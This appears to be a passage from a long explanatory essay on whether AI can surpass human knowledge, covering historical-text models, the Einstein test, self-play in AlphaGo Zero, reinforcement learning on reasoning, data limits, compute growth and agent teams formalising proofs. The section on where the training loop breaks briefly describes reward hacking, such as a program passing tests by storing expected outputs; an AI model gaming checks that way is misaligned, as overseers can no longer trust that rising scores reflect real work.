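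The limit of generalisation is harder to find. A long chain of deductions can lead a model to conclusions that none of the people it learned from suspected, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. But every such conclusion depends on facts and methods already in the sources, and outside mathematics it often needs a new test. Swanson could infer from published papers that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients, but doctors still had to run a trial to find out which patients benefited. Abreu and colleagues leave "skill discovery" out of their framework, so their results don't show whether a model could develop a concept that is absent from all its sources.

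## Whether human concepts set a ceiling

A model can go far beyond any one of the people whose writing it learned from by combining what they knew, but it might still be limited to their concepts. People developed concepts such as force and electric charge through centuries of observation and experiment, and a language model gets them ready-made from text. If models can't form new concepts, their lead over people may come only from speed, memory and breadth of knowledge.

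### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the "abstraction barrier". They credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner, who argues that computation alone can't discover basic new concepts, because only a being with experiences can connect symbols to physical reality. They also give a less philosophical reason to expect a barrier. Scientists formed their concepts by proposing ideas and testing them against the world, while current models learn mostly from the written results. If that is the whole problem, letting models learn by interacting with the world might solve it. But if Lerchner is right, the models would also need to have experiences in his sense.

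Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, where the only science in that text is from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

A model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably fail to derive general relativity, but a person with the same books would almost certainly fail too. More than two centuries passed between Newton's *Principia* and general relativity, and in that time a great many people invented the missing mathematics and ran the experiments. The thought experiment compares all of that work with one model that can't run experiments. A fairer test would be whether the model could take the next step, from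 Kepler's laws to Newton's.

Genewein and colleagues concede that the barrier might hold back each model without holding back large groups of them. Even if every copy stayed near human level, millions of copies dividing up the work might outperform human organisations. But it isn't clear that such groups would meet the paper's own definition of superintelligence, which requires beating tens of thousands of experts at virtually every task. Human research fields produce new concepts, and if no single copy can form one, it isn't obvious that a million copies could. Genewein and colleagues leave open which kinds of problem such groups could solve.

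### The Einstein test

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis proposed testing for general intelligence by training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The early cutoff is necessary because ordinary models have been trained on text that explains the theory. 科技日报's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, describes the proposal and several attempts at similar tests.

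*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI by whether it can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. An earlier version of the paper, from 2025, treats success as a strong signal of superintelligence, because the system would match the creativity of some of the greatest minds in history. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) instead turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the technical terms. This costs far less than training a new model on old text, but a model that has read modern textbooks may recognise the idea behind the puzzle.

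Hassabis's test is easier than it sounds because of its 1911 cutoff. In 1907, Einstein realized that acceleration has the same local effects as gravity, and he published the idea that year, so a complete collection of texts up to 1911 would include it. A model trained on those texts would have Einstein's starting point, but it would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time, and then find the right equations.

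### Models trained on old texts

As of April 2026, the largest model of this kind was talkie, which has 13 billion weights (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are out of copyright in the United States. General relativity is in the training text, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test, but researchers could check whether it can anticipate later work such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

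Keeping later knowledge out of the training text was difficult. Some documents have the wrong date, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but talkie could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Because of such leaks, an apparent discovery by the model might just repeat something in its training text.

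Old text is also hard to learn from because scanning software makes so many mistakes. In controlled experiments using the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

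Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on modern web pages, to see how much the old text limited talkie. Talkie scored lower than the second model on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

The researchers also tested whether models trained on old text could learn to program in Python, a language invented about sixty years after their cutoff. They put a few example programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts at each new problem. The models did far worse than their modern twins and solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet,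 and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Scores rose slowly but steadily with more training computation.

Talkie's developers planned to follow it with a GPT-3-level model, which they hoped to release in the summer of 2026. They also estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Even that model would be far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026.

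Michael Hla, an independent researcher, used an earlier cutoff. He trained his model, Machina Mirabilis, only on text written before 1900 and tried to get it to produce the ideas behind quantum mechanics and relativity. According to 科技日报, he described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator. The model mostly failed, and tended to imitate the language of old physics texts without connecting the phenomena.

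It did once suggest that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy. But the model didn't develop the idea, which may have come from its training text. In the 1890s the physicist George Stokes had described X-rays as a succession of independent pulses.

The difficulty of these tests depends heavily on which ideas the cutoff lets in:

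| Cutoff | Important ideas already in the text | Left to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Before Newton (DeepMind's thought experiment) | Kepler's laws | Calculus, universal gravitation, electromagnetism, relativity |
| 1900 (Hla's model) | Newton's and Maxwell's laws, the geometry of curved spaces | Packets of light, special and general relativity |
| 1911 (Hassabis's test) | Special relativity, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration | Gravity as curved space and time |
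| 1930 (talkie) | General relativity, quantum mechanics | Turing's theory of computation |

Hla's cutoff is the more demanding of the two that could test for relativity, but his description of the elevator gave the model much of the idea it was supposed to find.

### From scarce data to a new principle

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks current language models lack one of the kinds of reasoning that discovery requires. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes three kinds, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If rain wets streets and it has rained, then the street is wet. Induction finds a rule from many cases. If the street was wet every time it rained, then rain wets streets. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising. If the street is unexpectedly wet, then perhaps it rained. Abduction can also propose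 an entirely new rule, which Zahavy believes language models can't do.

He argues that Einstein couldn't have found general relativity by induction, because the existing predictions were almost all correct. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that objects fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, as Newton's theory assumed. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, which turned by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws predicted. At that rate, the error would take more than 1,100 years to reach the 8 arcminutes that made Kepler give up circular orbits. Astronomers attributed the discrepancy to an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan.

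A system trained to reduce prediction errors would have had very little error left to reduce. Zahavy adds that a system selecting the simplest description of the data might also have chosen Vulcan, since adding a planet is simpler than replacing the geometry of space.

Deduction could not have supplied the theory's starting principles either, because deduction needs principles to start from. Zahavy thinks Einstein found them by imagining a physical experience. A physicist stands in a closed box that accelerates steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor accelerates toward all of them equally, so they seem to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that the effects of acceleration and gravity were the same phenomenon. Zahavy argues that language models can't find principles this way because they have only words, with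 no sensations to connect them to. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and observe the results.

Zahavy does think a modern model given Einstein's principles could plausibly derive general relativity. It might also have avoided a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak. Zahavy even thinks an AI could notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

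That last concession weakens his argument, because a contradiction between two successful theories is also a sign that something is wrong, and a model can look for contradictions without new data. It's also unclear whether the elevator idea requires a body. Physicists had long known and written that all objects fall at the same rate, and Einstein could explain his thought experiment in words. He reported that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, but that doesn't show that a system that works with text couldn't find the idea. Zahavy's history makes a good case that more data alone would not have led to general relativity, but he doesn't show by experiment that language models can't make the jump.

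Even a model that could only deduce might reach conclusions that the inventors of its concepts never expected. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives an example from general relativity. In 1917 Einstein found that his equations did not allow a universe that was full of matter and never changed size. He added a term to make such a universe possible, but in 1929 Edwin Hubble established that the light from distant galaxies is stretched in proportion to their distance, a sign that the universe is expanding. A system that worked out the consequences of the original equations could have predicted that the universe changes size, even though Einstein refused to believe it. So even if human concepts set a ceiling, it may be far above what people have so far worked out from them.

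### Recognising an idea worth years of work

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) agree that AI has not made a discovery like Einstein's but give a different reason. They sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories. Category A covers new solutions, predictions and devices, including AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes. Category B covers new equations and laws, such as Kepler's, and AI has contributed some of these, including a formula for estimating the concentration of dark matter. Category C covers new principles and mathematical frameworks, such as calculus and general relativity, and they found no AI discovery in this category.

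One argument is that AI has more trouble judging which ideas are worth pursuing than coming up with them. AI has recently disproved mathematical conjectures using constructions that experts had not expected, and on this view new ideas are easy to find in a large enough space of possibilities. Pursuing one can take years, and Einstein worked on relativity for about a decade. The best physicists seem to have a feeling for which questions are both deep and solvable, but they rarely write down how they choose, so models have little text to learn this from.

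Training may also push models away from revolutionary ideas. Predicting text and pleasing human raters both favour answers that sound plausible to most people in a field, and revolutionary ideas sound wrong to most of them at first. Shalyt and colleagues suggest training AI systems to hold on to an unpopular idea for a long time while they gather evidence for and against it.

Hla's model produced something close to a good idea and then dropped it, which fits this account better than Zahavy's, though one answer from a weak model is very little evidence. The recent mathematical results also fit. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT and one of the researchers behind the orbit experiments, told *Nature* that an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős was real conceptual progress. He thinks the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in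 the mathematical literature. If he is right, AI systems can already form some new concepts, but how large and useful those concepts can be is still uncertain.

The absence of AI discoveries in Category C is weak evidence of a permanent limit. Such discoveries are rare even among physicists, and AI systems have been producing original research for only a few years. Shalyt and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI could invent mathematics it can't explain to people. People might then have trouble recognising that it had made a discovery.

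### What passing or failing would show

A failure by talkie or Machina Mirabilis is almost no evidence of a ceiling, because the models are too weak. Talkie has less than a fifth as many weights as Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, and was trained on less than a fifth as many tokens. Chinchilla's training data included modern mathematics, yet it did only slightly better than guessing on college mathematics questions. A weaker model that can't discover general relativity probably couldn't follow the derivation either.

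Failure also doesn't show that a model is below human level, because the test compares it with one of the best scientists in history, who worked on the problem for years. More than a billion people were alive in 1911, and only Einstein is known for completing the theory, with help from Grossmann and competition from the mathematician David Hilbert. A model could be a better physicist than nearly everyone of that time and still fail.

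A failure would be more informative if the model were much stronger. It would have to match the experts of 1911 on the physics of their day and derive the right equations when given Einstein's principles, yet never find those principles on its own in many long attempts. That would be good evidence that training on human text leaves out something important. It wouldn't establish Lerchner's broader claim about computation, because a different kind of training might succeed.

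Collecting thousands of the model's proposals about gravity could help researchers decide between Zahavy's view and that of Shalyt and colleagues. If Zahavy is right, the proposals should not include the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. If Shalyt and colleagues are right, the proposals might well include it, but the model would not single it out as the one to pursue.

For the same reason, a success would count for much less if people chose the winning answer. Researchers who know general relativity could search ten thousand proposals for the one that resembles it, but they would be supplying the judgement that the model may lack. A success would be convincing only if the model picked out the theory itself and the researchers ruled out leaks from later texts. Such a success would refute the claim that models trained on human text can't get beyond the concepts in it. With a 1911 cutoff,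 though, a sceptic could still reply that the model had only combined Einstein's early idea with existing geometry. An earlier cutoff would remove that objection but leave even less text to train on. And because a person has already found the theory, passing the test would show that a model can equal Einstein, but not how far it could go beyond him.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest another test that avoids both the leaks and the shortage of old text. Researchers could invent a world with its own hidden laws, give an AI system observations from it, and see whether the system finds a simple theory that explains them. The system could be as capable as any modern model, because no one has written about that world's physics. If AI passed both these tests and the historical ones but still produced no comparable advance in real physics, Shalyt and colleagues think the limit might be in physics itself.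 The remaining theories could be too complicated to find or too hard to test, for people as well as AI.

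## Training that goes beyond human text

A program that learns a game from its rules alone, much like an AI system in an invented world, can't get help from anything people have written, so it has to make its own training data. The program proposes many answers, a verifier scores them, training makes the high-scoring answers more likely, and the improved program proposes new answers.

Suppose a program solves a puzzle in 2 of 100 attempts. A verifier picks out those two, and training on them might raise the success rate to 10 in 100, which gives the next round more correct solutions to train on. Because nobody has to know the solution in advance, repeating this process can take a system beyond its developers' abilities wherever checking an answer is easier than finding one.

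### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The first AlphaGo began by imitating people. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's next move, and it was right 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves it had played more likely if it won and less likely if it lost. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated people, which corresponds to an Elo gap of at least 240 points.

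AlphaGo also searched ahead before moving, and the network trained to imitate human moves guided this search better than the stronger network trained further by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning had concentrated on a single best move. Reinforcement learning reduces the variety of language models' outputs in a similar way.

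*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games. It began by playing at random. In each position, its network suggested moves, and a search ran 1,600 simulations to choose between them. The search usually found better moves than the network's first choice, so training adjusted the network to match the search, and also to predict the winner. The improved network then made the next search stronger. The final version had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, which shows how much search could improve its moves.

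After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. The 100–0 match described earlier came after three days and 4.9 million practice games. A larger network then trained for 40 days.

| Program | Human games in training | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, 2016 | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, 2017 | yes, at the start | 4,858 |
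| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | none | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero won 89 of its 100 games against AlphaGo Master, close to the score of about 87% that the Elo formula predicts. Master had learned from human games, but it also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. A cleaner comparison used two networks of the same design. The network trained on human games was better at predicting human moves, but the one trained by self-play beat it within a day of training.

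AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play and later favored variants that nobody had known. In Go, at least, human concepts did not limit what the program could learn. But the rules of Go also gave it a perfect way to check its results, and few other subjects have one.

### From Go to mathematics and code

In Go, training can start with random play, because every game has a winner. A program that wrote random tokens would almost never produce a valid proof, so developers start with a pretrained model, called the base model, whose first guesses come from human text. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes correct answers common enough to find, but also keeps the model close to what it would have written without further training.

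One widely used method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same question. The verifier gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the program calculates

advantage = (r − group mean)/group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out. This happens most often with the problems the model most needs to learn from.

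### More ability or more reliability

If a model learns only from problems it already solves occasionally, training may just make it more reliable at solving them. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a problem the model solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of counting as solved at k = 256.

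They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate for a single attempt, but the trained model solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. The base model also did better with many attempts on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. It solved 23, while a trained version solved only 19 of those 23. Small models can learn more than this, since training a similar model on a stronger model's written solutions raised its score at every number of attempts.

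Some correct answers at large k are luck. Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems and judged that most of these problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They were too generous in at least one case. A solution they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later gets 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is right. Their programming results followed the same pattern, but luck is a less likely explanation there because a program has to pass a set of tests.

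Later studies often found the same thing. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a base model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the school mathematics problems that the small model had seemed to get right only after training. Short training mostly improved the formatting of answers, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning. But Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged training does expand the set of problems a model can solve.

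The evidence of new ability is better in tasks that combine skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught models individual functions, such as f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination, and the skill carried over to new settings. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that had learned the component skills still outperformed its earlier version when both had hundreds of attempts. A model that had memorised examples of the combined task only became more reliable, since its earlier version caught up within 32 attempts.

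*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69%, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the base model could already solve the chains occasionally. But if training can teach new combinations of skills, each combination can become a component of the next, and a model might build advanced abilities from ordinary ones.

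Models still have to get the component skills from somewhere. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had learned to reason only forwards or only backwards on artificial mathematics problems stopped improving at about 60% and 50% accuracy, respectively. No model invented the strategy it lacked. A model that had learned both did better because training taught it when to use each.

Cai and colleagues used a teacher to supply the missing parts. Ordinary training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. When they first gave each model a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty problems at the edge of its ability, and did this in three rounds, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. A few examples can evidently make a large difference, but this method can't help a system that is already ahead of every available teacher.

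The question was still open in October 2026, when Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested a newer small model on 120 AIME problems in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). Training raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from about 10% to 20%, but it solved about 61% of the problems within 256 attempts both before and after training. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model did, was enough to produce 35% of the single-attempt gain.

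The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. These substitutions changed about 4% of tokens and recovered about 90% of the gain. The combination solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, clearly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained model's decisions therefore seem more valuable than its own pass@256 score suggests, perhaps because training also made its answers less varied.

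In small models, ordinary reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, but it can also teach the model to combine them in new ways.

These experiments provide little evidence about the leading systems, because the largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion weights. The distinction also matters less as k grows. If a base model would find a proof once in a billion attempts, training it to find the proof every time would, in practice, give it a new ability.

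### The supply of human text

Reinforcement learning also matters because human text is running short. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, or roughly 500 trillion tokens. Only 10% to 40% of that text is good enough to use, but developers can train on the same text several times, so the estimated effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

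In 2024 the largest published training sets had about 15 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in a little over three years. Villalobos and colleagues' full model estimates when developers will be using the whole stock, with a median date of 2028 and an 80% chance that it happens between 2026 and 2032. It could happen sooner if developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run.

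Such forecasts can change a lot. The study's 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than collections of books and papers. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* reports that the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, still cites a range of 2026 to 2032.

Progress would continue after the text ran out. In the scaling formula described earlier, D would stop growing and the term B/D^b would stay fixed, but larger models would still reduce A/N^a. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could be worth as much as a hundredfold increase in training computation before the gains levelled off. Paying people to write more would hardly help, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

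### Training on a model's own output

Models write far more cheaply than people do. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But training on unchecked model output can make later models worse. Villalobos and colleagues cite a finding by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that when each model is trained on the previous model's output, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic.

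When models train on text written by earlier models, rare words and facts disappear first. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of human text, and a model writes 1,000 words to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears. If it doesn't, the successor won't learn to use it, and later models can't recover it from the successor's writing. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain much rarer facts.

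Developers can reduce the damage by keeping human text in the mix, making the generated text more varied, or filtering it with a verifier. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and kept improving, because the result of each game gave it information that its network didn't already have. A proof checker provides the same kind of information about proofs. Filtering removes errors, but a model trained only on correct answers can still lose the rare ones, as the falling pass@256 scores suggest.

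### The Era of Experience

David Silver, the first author of both Go papers, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, believe that human data would limit AI even if there were plenty of it. Their 2025 essay "The Era of Experience" argues that imitating humans can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at many of the most important ones. Existing text doesn't contain new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because they are beyond what people currently understand. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) reports their view that developers will soon have extracted most of what human data can teach AI about mathematics, programming and science.

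Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn mainly from the results of their own actions. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises their argument that experience, unlike human text, has no limit. Experience can also improve as the learner does. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its opponent was always as strong as it was, whereas a collection of human games stays as good as the people who played them.

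The argument is most convincing for facts that nobody has observed, such as the effect of an untested drug. Villalobos and colleagues likewise expect that models will probably have to learn from the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge of it. The argument is less convincing for mathematics, where a model could in principle deduce new theorems from axioms already in its training text. But finding a long proof takes search, and a model can get better at searching by practicing with a proof checker.

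### Where the loop breaks

No program can reliably score a business strategy, a work of history or a proposal for a new field of research. Developers can use human raters instead, but raters reward what looks good to them. Human ability then limits the training again, though less strictly, because people can often recognise better work than they could produce.

A flawed verifier can be worse than none. A verifier that checks only final answers would give full marks to a solution in which two mistakes cancel out, and training would make such reasoning more likely. Similarly, a program can pass a fixed set of tests by storing the expected outputs without solving the problem. As a system gets better at raising its score, it becomes more likely to find these flaws, and the score can keep rising after its work has stopped improving.

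A system trained with an exact score can still fail in situations that its training never covers. KataGo also learned by playing against itself, with every game scored correctly under the rules of Go. It still lost to the encirclement trick described earlier, probably because such positions rarely came up in its own games.

The loop also slows down when the verifier is a physical experiment. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days of training, or about 19 a second. The trial of fish oil for Raynaud's patients took six weeks, so running 4.9 million trials of that length, ten thousand at a time, would take 56 years. A system that chose its experiments well would need far fewer. Simulations could replace some of them, but a simulation with errors is a flawed verifier, and finding the errors takes real experiments.

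## Speed, copies and teams

Slow experiments limit how fast a system can learn about the world, but they don't limit how fast it thinks or how many copies of it can work at once. A model no cleverer than a good engineer might therefore outperform a large engineering firm. In Bostrom's terms, it would be a speed or collective superintelligence, but not a quality superintelligence.

### Advantages that grow with computing power

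Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital systems that grow as computers improve. Language models can already read several books within seconds. Faster hardware speeds up their thinking, and more hardware lets them explore many lines of reasoning at once. The models can also hold far more in working memory than a person, and they have memorised large parts of the internet.

An operator can also move a model to a better computer, pause it, or copy it exactly, including everything it has in memory. After one system has spent a week learning how a company's software works, the operator can make a thousand copies with the same knowledge. A firm that wanted a thousand human engineers with that knowledge would have to train each of them.

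Copies of a model can share what they learn more directly than people can. During training, each copy calculates adjustments to the weights from its own examples, and developers can average these adjustments and apply the result to every copy. A surgeon can describe a difficult operation to colleagues but can't copy the skill into their brains. For now, models share learning this way mostly during training, because developers usually leave a model's weights fixed once people are using it.

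Brains may have some advantages over machines. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. They also cite an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that people form deep, simplified models of the world because they can communicate so little per second. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data might never need to form such models. AI systems trained on human text do seem to pick up many human abstractions, but it's unclear whether that solves the problem.

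### Ten billion times in ten years

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. According to Genewein and colleagues, each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation every year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient a year. Together these give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10^10, or ten billion. If developers used all of it to run today's models, they could replace each copy they run now with more copies than there are people alive.

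Small changes in the yearly rates make an enormous difference over a decade:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 10 times | 10 billion times |
| Spending stops growing | about 4 times | about 1 million times |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold | 22.5 times | about 33 trillion times |

The sixfold figure comes from a more recent estimate, so the algorithmic trend is hard to measure. The growth in spending is the least likely to last. At 2.5-fold a year, an industry that spent $100 billion this year would spend about $950 trillion a year a decade from now, several times the output of the world economy. The hardware trend has the longest record, at six decades.

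The cost of a fixed task would fall quickly even without growth in spending. Genewein and colleagues calculate that work costing $1 billion in computation today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. But the number of copies could grow far more slowly than effective compute, because more capable systems may need much more computation per copy and developers may use a large share of the supply for research.

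In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate a higher rate for training, more than 30-fold a year. They multiply 4.5-fold yearly growth in computation by a threefold gain from algorithms and another threefold gain from later training and better tools. The last factor is an informal estimate by Anthropic. The growth in computation is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold for 2022 to 2024. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the total with global human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year.

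### Thinking 10,000 times faster

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that existing hardware could support human-style thought at 10,000 times human speed. They compare transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire only about a hundred times a second. They assume that a machine needs 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural signal. At a billion operations a second, it could process a million signals a second, which is 10,000 times the neuron's rate.

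Yudkowsky and Soares assume the figure of 1,000 steps, which they consider generous. That figure covers passing on a signal but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They say there is no consensus on how much that computation would take, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand steps in sequence. They also assume that someone knows which circuits to build. The estimate leaves out the time computers spend moving data between memory and processors, which can become the main delay in large models.

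Present models come close to this figure only when they read. A person reading 300 words a minute would need 15 hours to read three books of 90,000 words each, so a model that read them in ten seconds would be 5,400 times as fast. Models can read this quickly because they process many tokens of an existing text at once. Writing is much slower because each new token depends on the ones before it.

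*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 AI agents wrote about 2 billion tokens in 28.7 hours. Each agent averaged about 19 tokens a second, or roughly 870 words a minute, which is about six times the speed of ordinary speech. This average includes time spent waiting for other software, so the agents must have written faster at times. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), an optional fast mode makes writing up to 2.5 times faster, but the model would still be hundreds of times slower than the 10,000-fold estimate.

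Words per minute are a crude measure of thinking speed. A model that takes 30 seconds to write code that would take a programmer an hour is 120 times as fast at that task, regardless of how fast the programmer talks. But no current evidence supports a general 10,000-fold advantage. That estimate is better read as a claim about what hardware allows, and the way today's models think uses little of that speed.

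### Two proofs that people already had

The agents in that run were formalising a proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. They used Lean, a programming language designed for this. Proofs written for people skip many obvious steps, but Lean requires all of them, so formalising a long proof takes a lot of work.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected formalising it to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running its model Claude formalised the proof in 11 days. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, and a researcher only occasionally told them what to prove next.

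Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which others, so that any agent could find something useful to prove. The tools for organising the work mattered as well as the number of agents.

Axiom Math, an AI company, completed an even larger project in October 2026. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, spread across more than 500 articles by about a hundred mathematicians. The agents' version has 43.1 million lines.

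Fifteen people took six years to formalise the Feit–Thompson theorem, one of the results the classification depends on, according to 科学网's *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (2026), a Chinese news report. The agents were far faster, but both projects checked proofs that people already had. The Fermat agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalisation can now do.

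Axiom's project did require some new mathematics. It had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record, and it produced a new result in group theory. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, describe a problem in a published argument for one important theorem. They avoided the problem by using a different argument. AI systems have also found entirely new proofs, but these two projects are mainly evidence of how much work a team of copies can do when a verifier catches its mistakes.

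### Work that has to wait

Speeding up most of a project may do little for the whole. A formula known as Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up S:

S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that work gets. Suppose a ten-year project includes one year of experiments that nobody can hurry. If AI does the other nine years' work a thousand times faster, that part takes about three days, but the experiments still take a year. With p = 0.9 and s = 1,000, the formula gives S = 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9.

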